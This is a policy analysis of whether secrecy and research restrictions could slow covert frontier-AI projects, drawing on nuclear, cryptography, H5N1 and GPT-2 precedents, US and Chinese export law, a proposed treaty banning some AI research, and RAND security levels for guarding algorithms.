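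After that, a shortage of uranium slowed the Soviet project more than a lack of knowledge did. By June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, but the Soviet government still did not know where it would get its uranium. Its scientists found about a hundred tons of uranium oxide in occupied Germany, which the project's director believed had saved a year in building the first reactor. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, four years after Stalin ordered a crash programme. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project, at least half of them in mining and prospecting.

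### The hydrogen bomb and *The Progressive*

After World War II, many of the atomic bomb's designers argued that there was "no secret to be kept", according to *A tale of openness and secrecy* in Physics Today. In autumn 1945, nine young physicists at the University of Pennsylvania set out to learn how the bomb worked and publish the details, against the War Department's wishes.

The American government had a stronger case for secrecy about the hydrogen bomb, because no spy seems to have given away the working design. Fuchs reported on an early meeting about the bomb, but the ideas he passed on were misleading. Soviet scientists still arrived at a design with similar features and tested it in November 1955, three years after the first American test. Secrecy may have delayed the Soviet program, but it did not stop it, because the program had excellent physicists and a determined government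 behind it.

In 1979 Howard Morland, a journalist with little scientific training, worked out the main principles of the hydrogen bomb from unclassified publications, interviews and visits to weapons plants. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to print his article to show how little secrecy about the bomb achieved. In March the government persuaded a federal judge to forbid publication under a law that treats information about nuclear weapons as secret even when private citizens work it out for themselves.

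The order held for six months. During that time a researcher found a report with more sensitive design information on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected material on nuclear weapons, described the design in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. One newspaper printed the letter on 16 September, and the government dropped its case the next day. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November.

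The lawsuit drew far more attention to the article than the magazine could have. Before the case, a foreign weapons designer could not have known whether an amateur's reconstruction was right, but the government's sworn statements confirmed that the important parts were. No country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb with the article's help. This is weak evidence that publication was safe, because a country would first need a working fission bomb to set off a hydrogen bomb, and the states able to go further had other sources.

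### Public-key cryptography

Cryptography comes closest to the comparison that AI laboratories could make, because a secret agency later released its dated internal papers.

Older ciphers require the sender and receiver to share a secret key, which somebody has to deliver safely. In January 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, showed that this was unnecessary in principle. The receiver could publish one key for locking messages and keep a different one for unlocking them. Ellis did not know of a mathematical operation that would do this, but Clifford Cocks, a new recruit trained in number theory, found one in November 1973. The receiver multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to scramble a message, but unscrambling it requires the two primes, and nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them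 from a large enough product. Two months later Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that others can hear.

GCHQ disclosed this work in December 1997. By then academics had long since rediscovered all of it.

| Method | Found in secret | Found openly | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key encryption | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 6.8 years |
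| Encryption with prime numbers | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3.4 years |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | Williamson, January 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 2.8 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | about 16 years |

The method in the last row is an attack on ciphers in which the attacker encrypts pairs of slightly different messages and studies how the results differ. IBM's engineers discovered it while designing the Data Encryption Standard, which the American government adopted in 1977. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained in 1994 that they had kept quiet after discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), because the attack worked against many ciphers and gave the United States an advantage. It is unclear why this secret lasted so much longer than the others. Perhaps fewer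 people were looking for new attacks than for public-key encryption, which outsiders had a commercial reason to want. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, was working on public-key encryption by 1974.

The NSA and IBM would not explain some of the design choices in the Data Encryption Standard, and their silence led academics to suspect, wrongly, that the agency had built in a hidden weakness. Coppersmith's account shows that the designers had made those choices to resist differential cryptanalysis, an attack they were keeping secret. The distrust lasted for years, and only publication could have settled it.

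Secrecy also seems to have slowed GCHQ's own work. Ellis's problem went unsolved inside the agency for almost four years. When Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published much the same problem in 1976, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman solved it within about six months. This single comparison proves little, especially since Cocks reportedly needed less than an evening once a colleague described the problem to him. But that story suggests the problem went unsolved for so long because the right mathematician hadn't heard of it.

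The NSA tried to gain some control over open research on cryptography. In 1977 one of its employees, writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that publishing papers on the subject might violate export law. The researchers published anyway. By 1981 the most important methods were already public. That year a study group that included academics and the NSA's general counsel recommended that authors voluntarily send papers to the agency before publication so it could request changes.

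The voluntary system could fail if even one reader did not cooperate, as happened in 1989. Xerox submitted a paper on two new ciphers by Merkle, who by then worked there. The NSA asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox, a large government contractor, complied. But one of the paper's reviewers gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy campaigner, who posted it on the internet.

### The H5N1 influenza papers

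By early 2012, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed between people. In 2011 two laboratories, Ron Fouchier's in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin, separately produced altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which virologists use as stand-ins for people. The laboratories submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

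In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, asked both journals to print the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. The board could not compel them to do this, but they delayed publication. Influenza researchers also agreed in January to pause this type of experiment for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

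The journals never redacted the papers. Advocates of redaction had assumed that health officials and qualified scientists could still get the full versions, but participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February found no practical way to decide who qualified and to keep the details from spreading further. The researchers revised their papers and clarified that ferrets infected through the air with Fouchier's virus had not died. In March the board reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by twelve votes to six for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

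The request therefore delayed the details by about half a year. Nobody has shown that the delay hindered anyone who meant harm, or that the eventual publication helped them. Much was already public before the board acted, because Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and journalists had reported them. The board's intervention then made the experiments world news. Two laboratories had reached similar results within months of each other, which suggests that a third with similar skill and equipment could have done so without either paper.

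Some of the most useful information was that the experiment had worked, which a redacted paper would have confirmed as clearly as a full one. The board's members knew this, and chose to withhold the method because the conclusion was already public. The same reasoning applies to AI methods, as when competitors learned which approach to try from OpenAI's demonstration of o1.

### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that could write fairly coherent paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam, so it released only a version with about a twelfth as many weights. It published a paper describing the model's design and how it had collected the training text, but withheld the text and the training code. The decision was therefore mainly a test of withholding a finished model. The algorithm was hardly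 secret, since GPT-2 was a larger version of a model that OpenAI had released the year before.

OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement. In the meantime, it studied misuse and let a few universities examine the model.

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced a copy in June but, after discussions with OpenAI and others, decided not to release it. His copy later proved weaker than the original. On 22 August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently been graduate students at Brown University, released their own model of the same size. They estimated that the computing cost about $50,000. Neither had much experience with language models, and they argued that if they could replicate GPT-2, anyone with bad intentions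 could too.

The delay before the first full-size copy of GPT-2 became public was thus a little over six months. Several groups that could have released a model earlier chose not to, so OpenAI's example influenced some competitors. In November OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This doesn't establish whether the staged release prevented harm, because misuse was still hard to find after anyone could download the full model, and GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing.

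Critics complained at the time that the announcement exaggerated the danger and kept academics from checking the claims. It also led to headlines about a model too dangerous to release, which gave students a reason to rebuild it, and most of the instructions were in the paper.

### How AI differs from these cases

Ord (2022) advises readers to treat the history of the atomic bomb as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land", not as a map. Several differences between the development of the bomb and that of AI affect what withholding results could achieve.

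Physical bottlenecks made nuclear secrets less important than they seemed. Germany produced under 14 tons of uranium metal during the whole war, too little to load a modest American reactor once, and the Soviet Union had a bomb design before it had a supply of uranium. Chips are the nearest equivalent for AI, but a better algorithm reduces the number of chips a project needs. The idea of making bombs from plutonium similarly eased the shortage of bomb material, but a government had to build reactors and chemical plants before it could benefit, while a programmer can often use a new algorithm within days. The nuclear record may therefore understate how much a leaked method would help a covert AI project, and how much secrecy would hinder one.

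AI results would probably be harder to withhold, however, because so many more people work in the field. Six physicists could review American fission papers by post because only a few laboratories did the work and most of the researchers knew one another. NeurIPS, one of several large AI conferences, received more than 21,000 submissions in 2025. With so many people working on similar problems, somebody would probably rediscover a withheld method sooner than academics rediscovered Cocks's encryption method. An agreement that also banned much of the research would reduce the number of researchers, which might bring AI closer to the cryptography of the early 1970s, when few people outside government worked on the subject.

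Commercial value can favour either secrecy or publication. Joliot published partly because he needed priority to raise money for nuclear power. AI companies already hide their best methods to protect their profits, so a rule requiring secrecy would extend what they already do. But they also use those profits to hire rivals' staff, and some release models openly to win users. Compensating young authors, as Szilard proposed, would cost far more in AI now than it would have in 1940.

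Flyorov learned from the missing papers that a project existed. Missing AI papers would not reveal that kind of secret, because everyone already knows that AI companies are working on better models, and the restrictions in a public agreement would be known too. But a rival could still learn which topics the censors care about. If reviewers approved most papers and blocked those on one kind of training, a rival could notice the gap and infer that this training was important. A rule covering a whole field reveals less than decisions about single papers, but it also withholds more harmless work. A public dispute over one paper reveals more than either, as the *Progressive* case showed.

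Finally, AI results go out of date quickly. The principles of a 1945 bomb still work, but GPT-2 was obsolete by mid-2020, when OpenAI described a successor with more than a hundred times as many weights. A short delay can therefore be useful in AI, but only if the laboratories achieve it repeatedly. Suppose every new method reached a covert project after the same lag, efficiency tripled each year, and the project did no research of its own. The lag would add to the 4.8 years that a project with 1/200 of the chips would need if it received every method immediately. GPT-2's six months would raise the total to 5.3 years, the 3.4 years of Cocks's secret to 8.2, and the 16 years of IBM's to almost 21. To keep the lag at 3.4 years, the declared laboratories would have to protect each year's discoveries from both theft and rediscovery for that long, throughout the agreement.

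## Rules that would restrict AI research or its publication

A government that wanted to keep AI methods from spreading for years would need to do more than ask authors to withhold them. The rules it could adopt range from voluntary norms to criminal bans on the research itself.

| Instrument | Who decides | What it covers | How it is enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary norms | Researchers, journals and companies | Whatever they agree to avoid or withhold | Reputation, sometimes grant conditions |
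| Review before publication | An employer, a funder or a state reviewer | Papers, code and models from certain organisations | Contracts or legal penalties |
| Export controls on know-how | A trade ministry | Technology passed to foreigners | Licences, fines and prison |
| Classification | A security agency | Listed subjects, sometimes including private work | Criminal law |
| Research bans | Legislators or a treaty body | The work itself | Criminal law and inspections |

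### Norms and reviews

Scientists have sometimes accepted strict limits without a law. At the Asilomar conference of 1975, biologists agreed on guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms and ruled out some experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes. Scher and colleagues take this as evidence that researchers may give up work they are not sure they can contain. The next year, the biologists' public funder, the US National Institutes of Health, made similar guidelines a condition of its grants. Frontier AI companies are privately funded, so grant conditions would apply to academics but not to them.

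Reviews before publication could cover the companies too. In Scher's version, organisations with the skill to do forbidden research would send their results to inspectors, who might use automated classifiers to speed up their reviews. Many computer scientists now develop their code in public repositories, and those working on sensitive topics would have to stop doing so.

American courts will enforce an employee's agreement to submit writing for review before publication. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld a contract that required a former CIA officer to submit his book for review, although the government did not claim that the book revealed classified material. A government could put a similar clause into its contracts with AI companies. It would have much more trouble imposing reviews on researchers who had not signed such a contract.

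### American law and published research

Export controls apply to knowledge as well as goods. Under the "deemed export" rule, an American company that shares controlled technology with a foreign colleague in California is treated as exporting it and may need a licence from the Commerce Department. But the Export Administration Regulations exclude published technology, which they define as technology available to the public without limits on sharing it further. Posting technology on an open website counts as publishing it. The regulations also exclude fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish the results and have accepted no restrictions on doing so. A company can therefore generally remove an unclassified AI method from these controls by publishing it.

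This exclusion follows a policy that President Reagan set in 1985. National Security Decision Directive 189 established that the products of federally funded fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, the government is supposed to classify the work. It is not supposed to restrict unclassified work unless a statute provides otherwise. The directive was meant to prevent officials from informally discouraging publication of unclassified work. Because it is a presidential policy, a later president could replace it without Congress.

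In January 2025, the Biden administration extended export controls to AI models. Its rule required licences for exporting the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, but exempted models whose weights were public. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May. KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department later lifted the restrictions. Both measures applied to finished models, and neither would have prevented an American researcher from publishing a new training method.

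A rule against publishing such methods would probably conflict with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The closest case began when Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and the State Department told him that he needed an arms-export licence. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges decided two to one that his source code was speech and that the licensing system unlawfully restrained it. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case with more judges, but the government relaxed its encryption rules before they could decide. *Bernstein* is therefore weaker precedent than many people assume. However, another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* in 2000 that the Constitution protects source code.

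This protection has limits. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order barring a magazine from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. The judges agreed that the program was speech but allowed the government to regulate what it did when run. A court might treat a ready-to-run training program the same way. A paper that explains the idea in English would be harder to suppress, especially since it is dangerous only if a reader also has thousands of chips and several other methods.

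Two older statutes do allow secrecy. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret and even to stop using it. Agencies have placed hundreds of these orders on cryptographic inventions, according to Scher and colleagues. The law would do little to contain AI methods, because a company can avoid an order by not applying for a patent.

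The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which the government used against *The Progressive*, is broader. It makes information about nuclear weapons secret by default, a rule lawyers call the "born secret" doctrine. Whether the doctrine is constitutional remains unsettled, because the government dropped that case before the Supreme Court could consider it. The act does not apply to AI, so Congress would have to write an equivalent. Drafting one would be difficult because AI researchers could produce restricted information unintentionally, which rarely happens with nuclear weapons. For example, a new training method for an image classifier may also work for a frontier language model.

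### China's proposed controls

China is closer than the United States to controlling the export of AI methods themselves. Since 2020, its catalogue of prohibited and restricted export technologies has included AI for speech recognition, text recognition and personalised recommendations. Exporters of restricted items need preliminary approval before negotiating and a permit before transferring anything, according to Taipei Times' *China to curb some AI tech exports* (2020). A Chinese trade expert said at the time that these requirements applied even to transfers within one company.

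On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 more AI technologies to the country's export control list. Six would be banned from export and 17 would require a licence, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide from the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The most relevant item covers large models that were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, have at least two trillion weights, or rank in the world's top ten on some measure of performance or use. The draft would control these models' architecture, source code and training techniques as well as their weights, so a company could need a licence to send a foreign partner the training technique alone.

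The exemptions matter more for a covert project. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that the controls would not cover AI technology that had entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Foreigners could also keep using the models through apps and online services, although installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson quoted in Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* promised automatic licences for open-source development, which would apparently let the ministry learn about a release without preventing it.

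The public could comment on the proposal until 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as proposed. But one part has been in force since 16 October. Exporters must now register before they transfer ownership of any listed technology abroad, license it to foreigners or let a foreign owner take control of it.

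Even a mild rule can have perverse effects. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that the exemption for public technology gives companies a reason to release large models before the rule becomes final. It counts only four Chinese models with more than two trillion weights, and estimates that none had reached 10²⁶ operations by 20 October. But Chinese models are growing quickly, and the Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba plans models with five to ten trillion weights.

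Some companies have become more cautious instead. Ding and Anderson reported on 17 November that Alibaba had introduced its newest Qwen flagship without releasing the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced their new models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Ding and Anderson connect these decisions with the government's proposal. The connection is plausible for the cyber abilities, which the draft singles out, but weaker for Alibaba's weights, because Alibaba had already kept a leading Qwen model closed in April and a closed model earns more money.

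### MIRI's ban on discovery

The American and Chinese rules let companies research whatever they like, but the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would forbid some research. Its Article VIII restricts work that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. This includes research on better ways to train general-purpose models, ways to spread a training run over many unmonitored sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Researchers could still develop AI for a particular use, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, if their work did not also advance general abilities.

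An international office, the Research Controls division, would classify restricted research as either controlled or prohibited. Researchers could continue controlled research, but their government would have to monitor it and let the division review it. Nobody could do prohibited research, and members would also have to stop people from helping with it, including by funding, supervising, teaching or publishing it.

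Each member would send a representative to the division, which could redraw both boundaries as the science changed. In an emergency, the agreement's technical body could change them immediately. MIRI says such a change would last 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, objected. This procedure is more specific than the other main proposal, the AI Futures Project's scenario. A critic complains that the scenario describes at length how governments would monitor the world's compute but gives no procedure for deciding what to allow.

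Under Article IX, each country would have an agency to keep in touch with researchers, punish violations and receive reports of accidental discoveries. Scher and colleagues think the penalties might have to be severe, and suggest that governments consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers in other member countries, track where they worked, and station auditors in the riskiest organisations.

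The research rules would support limits on the size of training runs. The draft would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Some existing models exceeded the upper limit. DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for R1, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10²⁴ for the larger of its 2025 open models.

Better algorithms would undermine these limits just as they would the limit on chips. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a developer could match R1 with a legal run after about 15 months. After a little over four years, a run too small to need approval could match the largest run that was legal at the start. Keeping new methods secret would not solve this problem, because anyone who held one could still use it within the legal limits, and its discoverers could pass it on at any time. This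 is the main reason the draft restricts the discovery of new methods as well as their spread.

The draft also guards against a wholly new approach to AI that needs little compute and that chip controls and training limits would not stop. It therefore allows governments to extend the ban beyond machine learning to fields such as brain-inspired AI. That would put a small group of neuroscientists under the same rules as OpenAI. The extension is reasonable given Byrnes's scenario, in which a few researchers with cheap hardware find the decisive algorithm. But the ban would also be hardest to enforce in that scenario, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, because a few people with ordinary computers leave little for inspectors to find. Scher and colleagues also accept that the political will for their draft does not yet exist.

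### Checking for forbidden research

Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* considers how inspectors could catch violations by secret state projects, established AI companies and rogue academics. He thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work are the best ways to find a secret project. For companies that have declared themselves, he favours automated checks of their code and of what their AI models are working on.

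One of his most useful ideas is to have inspectors, or software acting for them, read the code of training runs on monitored chips and look for methods that were not already known. A covert project might test new methods on a small hidden cluster, then want a larger one to train a full model. Most large clusters would be under inspection, so the project would have to disguise its run as legal work. An unfamiliar method in the code would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research. The draft agreement has a similar check, under which medium-sized runs could use only approved methods.

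This check would confine a covert project to its own chips, which would be a serious handicap for a group with 16 chips and a smaller one for a state with 500,000. The check works best if reviewers know everything that researchers have legally discovered. If companies kept permitted methods secret from the inspectors, an unfamiliar technique might have come from legal research.

Reviews before publication would mainly catch careless or law-abiding researchers, since a spy would not submit papers for review. Rogue academics might publish without permission, perhaps because they believe in open science. Scher sees an advantage in this, because inspectors could find the violation by reading the open literature, as nuclear inspectors already do. But by then, people working on a covert project could have read the paper too.

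Scher also proposes protecting the algorithms and data that companies already have. If the leading companies neither published nor leaked them, outsiders would have to rely on the open-source community, which he estimates is perhaps several months behind the frontier. A state that had stolen some secrets might at least keep them from everyone else. He admits that these secrets are often small pieces of knowledge and hard to secure. He thinks securing them would delay a covert project at first but would not give lasting assurance that the project had made no progress.

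He guesses that research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, which is more encouraging for advocates of a ban. He reasons that most people and companies obey criminal laws, investors would leave, and forbidden research would carry a stigma. He says the figure depends on credible enforcement.

How much the ban would slow algorithmic progress depends on how strongly progress responds to research effort. Suppose algorithms would otherwise become three times as efficient each year, and the ban cuts effort to 10% of its former level. If the logarithmic rate of progress falls in proportion, the yearly gain drops to about 1.12-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient in a decade. If the rate instead follows the square root of effort, perhaps because the best ideas take only a few people, the yearly gain is about 1.4-fold and the gain over a decade is 32-fold.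 With effort at 1%, the square-root case gives a threefold gain in a decade. The ban would slow progress greatly in all these cases, but a 32-fold gain would still let a covert project use a smaller site, which would be harder for inspectors to find.

The guess also rests on people's fear of prison and disgrace, which would matter little if a covert project's own AI models did most of its research. But Scher notes that governments could monitor AI systems much more intrusively than they could monitor people, without raising the same legal and moral objections. Such monitoring would help only with systems running on chips the inspectors know about.

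### Adding chips instead of methods

The AI Futures Project would make up for slower algorithmic research by adding chips, which do not leak to a covert project. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson explains how dangerous this growing stock of compute could become. In the AI 2040 scenario, the world's compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. A government that feared such a collapse would be tempted to move first.

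The plan might also make dangerous methods public before they are banned. As Davidson describes it, companies may research new algorithms as long as they publish them, and an international consortium then decides which are too dangerous to use. A company that broke the deal could start using all the banned methods at once on its enormous clusters. A covert project, which never agreed to the deal, could read the same papers and use the methods too. Forbidding the research in advance, as the scenario does for some lines of work, avoids this problem only if officials can recognise a dangerous method before anyone has found it.

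The AI Futures Project proposes mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted permission from the other to keep running. If one side cheated, the other would cut off permission and destroy the cheater's data centres.

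Davidson doubts that a government would detect cheating within days, or act quickly enough if it did. He doubts most that it would choose to act, since it would expect to lose its own data centres in return. To prevent rapid rebuilding, the two sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robot-run industry, which by then might be most of the economy. His doubts seem well founded, because the threat deters only if both governments still believe, perhaps ten years and several leaders later, that a fast intelligence explosion would be worse than losing much of their industry.

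Davidson leans towards the opposite approach of adding no more chips and improving AI slowly through software. He concedes that software progress would probably leak to covert projects. If the declared projects replaced the scenario's first 100-fold increase in compute with a 100-fold gain in efficiency, the AI Futures Project's own guesses about leaks imply that a covert project's efficiency would rise by a factor of 22 under full publication, almost 9 under filtered release and about 2 with sealed laboratories. A covert project would gain nothing if the declared projects added chips instead, so Davidson's approach requires much more secrecy than AI 2040 does. He would also favour algorithms that work only at large scale, and design software to run badly on the older chips a covert project is likely to have.

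Davidson also thinks that scaling up compute is probably safer than improving software, because developers can use large models that reason in readable text. Improving software instead may require models that reason in strings of numbers nobody can read. His case for starting with software is partly that a government can add data centres later if software proves too risky, but persuading companies to destroy existing ones would be very hard. He is unsure which approach is safer overall. MIRI's draft would avoid both dangers by halting large training runs as well as the research, but the world would lose the benefits of better AI.

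### Drawing the line

Inspectors can count chips and operations, but reviewers would have to judge whether a paper would "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence, and they may have to do so before anyone knows what the method can do. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer tested it mainly on translation, so a sensible reviewer could have approved it as research on a particular application.

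Scher and colleagues would let researchers ask the Research Controls division for rulings, and the division could tighten its rules when a method proved more important than expected. Scher suggests that researchers register their plans in advance, which would prevent accidental violations and make deliberate ones harder to excuse. But he grants that the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict. Restricting a method after it has been published cannot make people forget it, so cautious officials would have a reason to forbid too much.

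These restrictions would harm permitted research. Scher and colleagues hope the damage outside AI would be negligible, but accept that the restrictions might be fairly broad within it. However, scientists in other fields depend on general improvements in AI, and a biologist's work could be restricted if it produced a better training method that also helped language models. Another of Scher's ideas is to limit code to 5% of a model's training data, so that the model could not automate forbidden research. This would probably also make the model worse at programming for hospitals and banks. Safety research would suffer too if it required experiments on more capable models. Advocates of a halt can reply that this harm is small compared with human extinction, which follows from their estimates of the risk. Someone who thinks the danger is much smaller will find the harm harder to justify.

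The powers needed to enforce a ban would also be useful to a repressive government, which could use the treaty as an excuse to read academics' messages, follow their careers and question them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, but about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences and tens of millions may know the basics. Scher warns of political repression and the suppression of legitimate research, and considers some mechanisms, such as protected channels for whistleblowers, much safer than others.

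Scher and colleagues answer that the present course carries the greater risk of tyranny, since a handful of people might control the first superintelligence. They would add international oversight, narrow powers and public reporting. Their answer supports preventing superintelligence, but it does not show that each research control would do more good than harm. A government could adopt the chip limits and whistleblower protections first, and monitor individual researchers only if there was evidence that the other measures were failing.

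### States outside the agreement and rival powers

A ban could send researchers abroad. MIRI warns that because relatively few people can advance frontier AI, even a few of them moving to a country outside the agreement would disproportionately help that country's projects. Companies might also move forbidden work there, and governments might hide their own forbidden work there.

The draft would bar people and companies from assisting forbidden research even when they are abroad. A citizen of a member country who taught or funded such research in another country would risk arrest. Members would offer former AI researchers paid work on safer topics, which would also make them more expensive to hire. Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's supervised chips, while those that refused would lose access to new chips and might face import bans on their AI services. MIRI expects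 that a state with little compute would need many years of research before its algorithms could offset the coalition's advantage. That is plausible if the coalition actually halted research, but the state would need less time if the coalition's own researchers kept publishing.

If only one country imposes restrictions, rivals can respond by investing more or by restricting their own exports. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. China added algorithms to its export control list in 2020, after the first Trump administration had threatened to ban TikTok. An analyst quoted by KSL sees the 2026 proposal as another response to Western restrictions. China is also trying to build its own version of each step in the chip supply chain, though MIRI considers its progress slow. China might have done this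 without American controls, so their effect on its investment is hard to measure.

Secrecy could also provoke a rival government, which could no longer read the other side's research and would have to guess how far it had advanced. A frightened government will probably guess high. A joint agreement with inspectors could reduce that fear. A country that restricted its research before such an agreement existed could not offer inspections, and its rival might respond to the secrecy by spending more.

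## Keeping algorithms secret inside laboratories

A publication ban would not stop spies or departing employees from taking a laboratory's methods, so the laboratory has to control its buildings, computers and staff. Even then, the measures that protect a finished model protect the ideas behind it much less well.

### Why a method is harder to guard than a model

AI 2040's limit on outgoing data is about one megabyte a second. Even a thief who used the whole allowance would need about 32 days to send out a model with 2.8 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, which gives the guards a month to notice. The same thief could send out a 100-kilobyte description of a training method in a tenth of a second. Stretching that to 32 days would require a cap of about one character every 28 seconds, and a researcher could still memorize the main idea and walk out with it.

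Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, compares stealing two terabytes of model weights with stealing one kilobyte of a company's most useful findings from the past month. By these figures the second theft is about two billion times smaller, though Dean puts it at about a million. He estimated that around 1,000 employees at a leading American company had fairly broad access to such findings and could probably reproduce them from memory.

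A company can choose where to store its model weights, but methods are harder to confine because people need them for their daily work. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, says that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops, but expects companies to increasingly confine weights to data centres. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), a method may exist in many places at once, such as code, documents, messages, screens and human memory. The 20 experts consulted for the report worried most about people, including honest employees who reveal too much at a conference or a party.

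Even the most valuable methods can be easy to steal. Participants in RAND's workshop pointed out that someone could have given away the central idea of the transformer in a casual conversation. Stolen weights would also reveal part of the method behind them, so a laboratory that wants to protect its algorithms has to protect its weights first and then add further measures.

### RAND's five levels

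In a 2024 RAND report on model weights, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it should stop. The 2026 report applies the same scale to algorithms. The levels are cumulative, and the last column lists some of what each one adds for algorithms.

| Level | Attacker | Attacker's budget | Protection for algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur working for several days | Up to $1,000 | Ordinary login, encryption and device security |
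| 2 | A capable professional working for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Sharing sensitive work only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Ten professionals working for months, or a disloyal employee | Up to $1 million | Formal compartments, staff screening and monitoring |
| 4 | 100 specialists with state support, working for a year | Up to $10 million | Separate encryption for each compartment, two-person access, strict travel rules |
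| 5 | 1,000 leading specialists with a major state's resources, working for years | Up to $1 billion | Isolated sites, one compartment per person, no remote work |

The definition of level 5 is more cautious than those of levels 1 to 4. A system at the lower levels can "likely" stop the attackers in question, but level 5 requires only a plausible claim that the system stops most of them.

Protecting algorithms at level 5 would affect researchers' private lives as well as their work. They would do the most sensitive work in shielded buildings whose networks have no outside connection. They would need a security clearance or something similar, could not work from home, would need permission for some travel and might have to live on site. Different compartments would buy from different suppliers, so that one compromised supplier could not expose them all. Managers could not make exceptions,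 even to repair a critical system that had failed.

RAND's version of level 5 also limits access to people cleared by a single country, and rules out routine sharing with foreign governments or foreign staff. But an agreement between the United States and China would have to admit foreign inspectors, because each government wants its own inside the other's laboratories. A jointly inspected laboratory therefore could not meet level 5 as RAND describes it, however strong its other security was. It might still keep its methods secret from everyone except the two governments.

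In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a level 5 standard for AI data centres that is meant to keep them as productive as possible. The standard should help protect model weights, which companies can keep in data centres, but it would do less to protect methods that researchers discuss in offices and remember.

### The levels companies have reached

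Companies reveal little about their security, so most published ratings are outsiders' estimates. In April 2025 Dean rated OpenAI's and Anthropic's protection of model weights at level 2 and thought Google's might be at level 3. Google DeepMind has claimed level 2. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* finds that claim credible but considers level 2 inadequate for current models. xAI has made a stronger claim, that its security would stop a motivated thief who did not work for a state. The same piece calls this very implausible.

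*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter essay written after April 2026, rates the frontier companies higher, at roughly level 3, which would stop criminal groups and disloyal employees but not states. It also describes a reported breach that April, in which an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Using a model is different from stealing its weights or learning how it was made, but the breach suggests that level 3 may be too high as a general rating. The higher estimate in 2026 is only weak evidence that security has improved since 2025, because different people made the two estimates without a common test.

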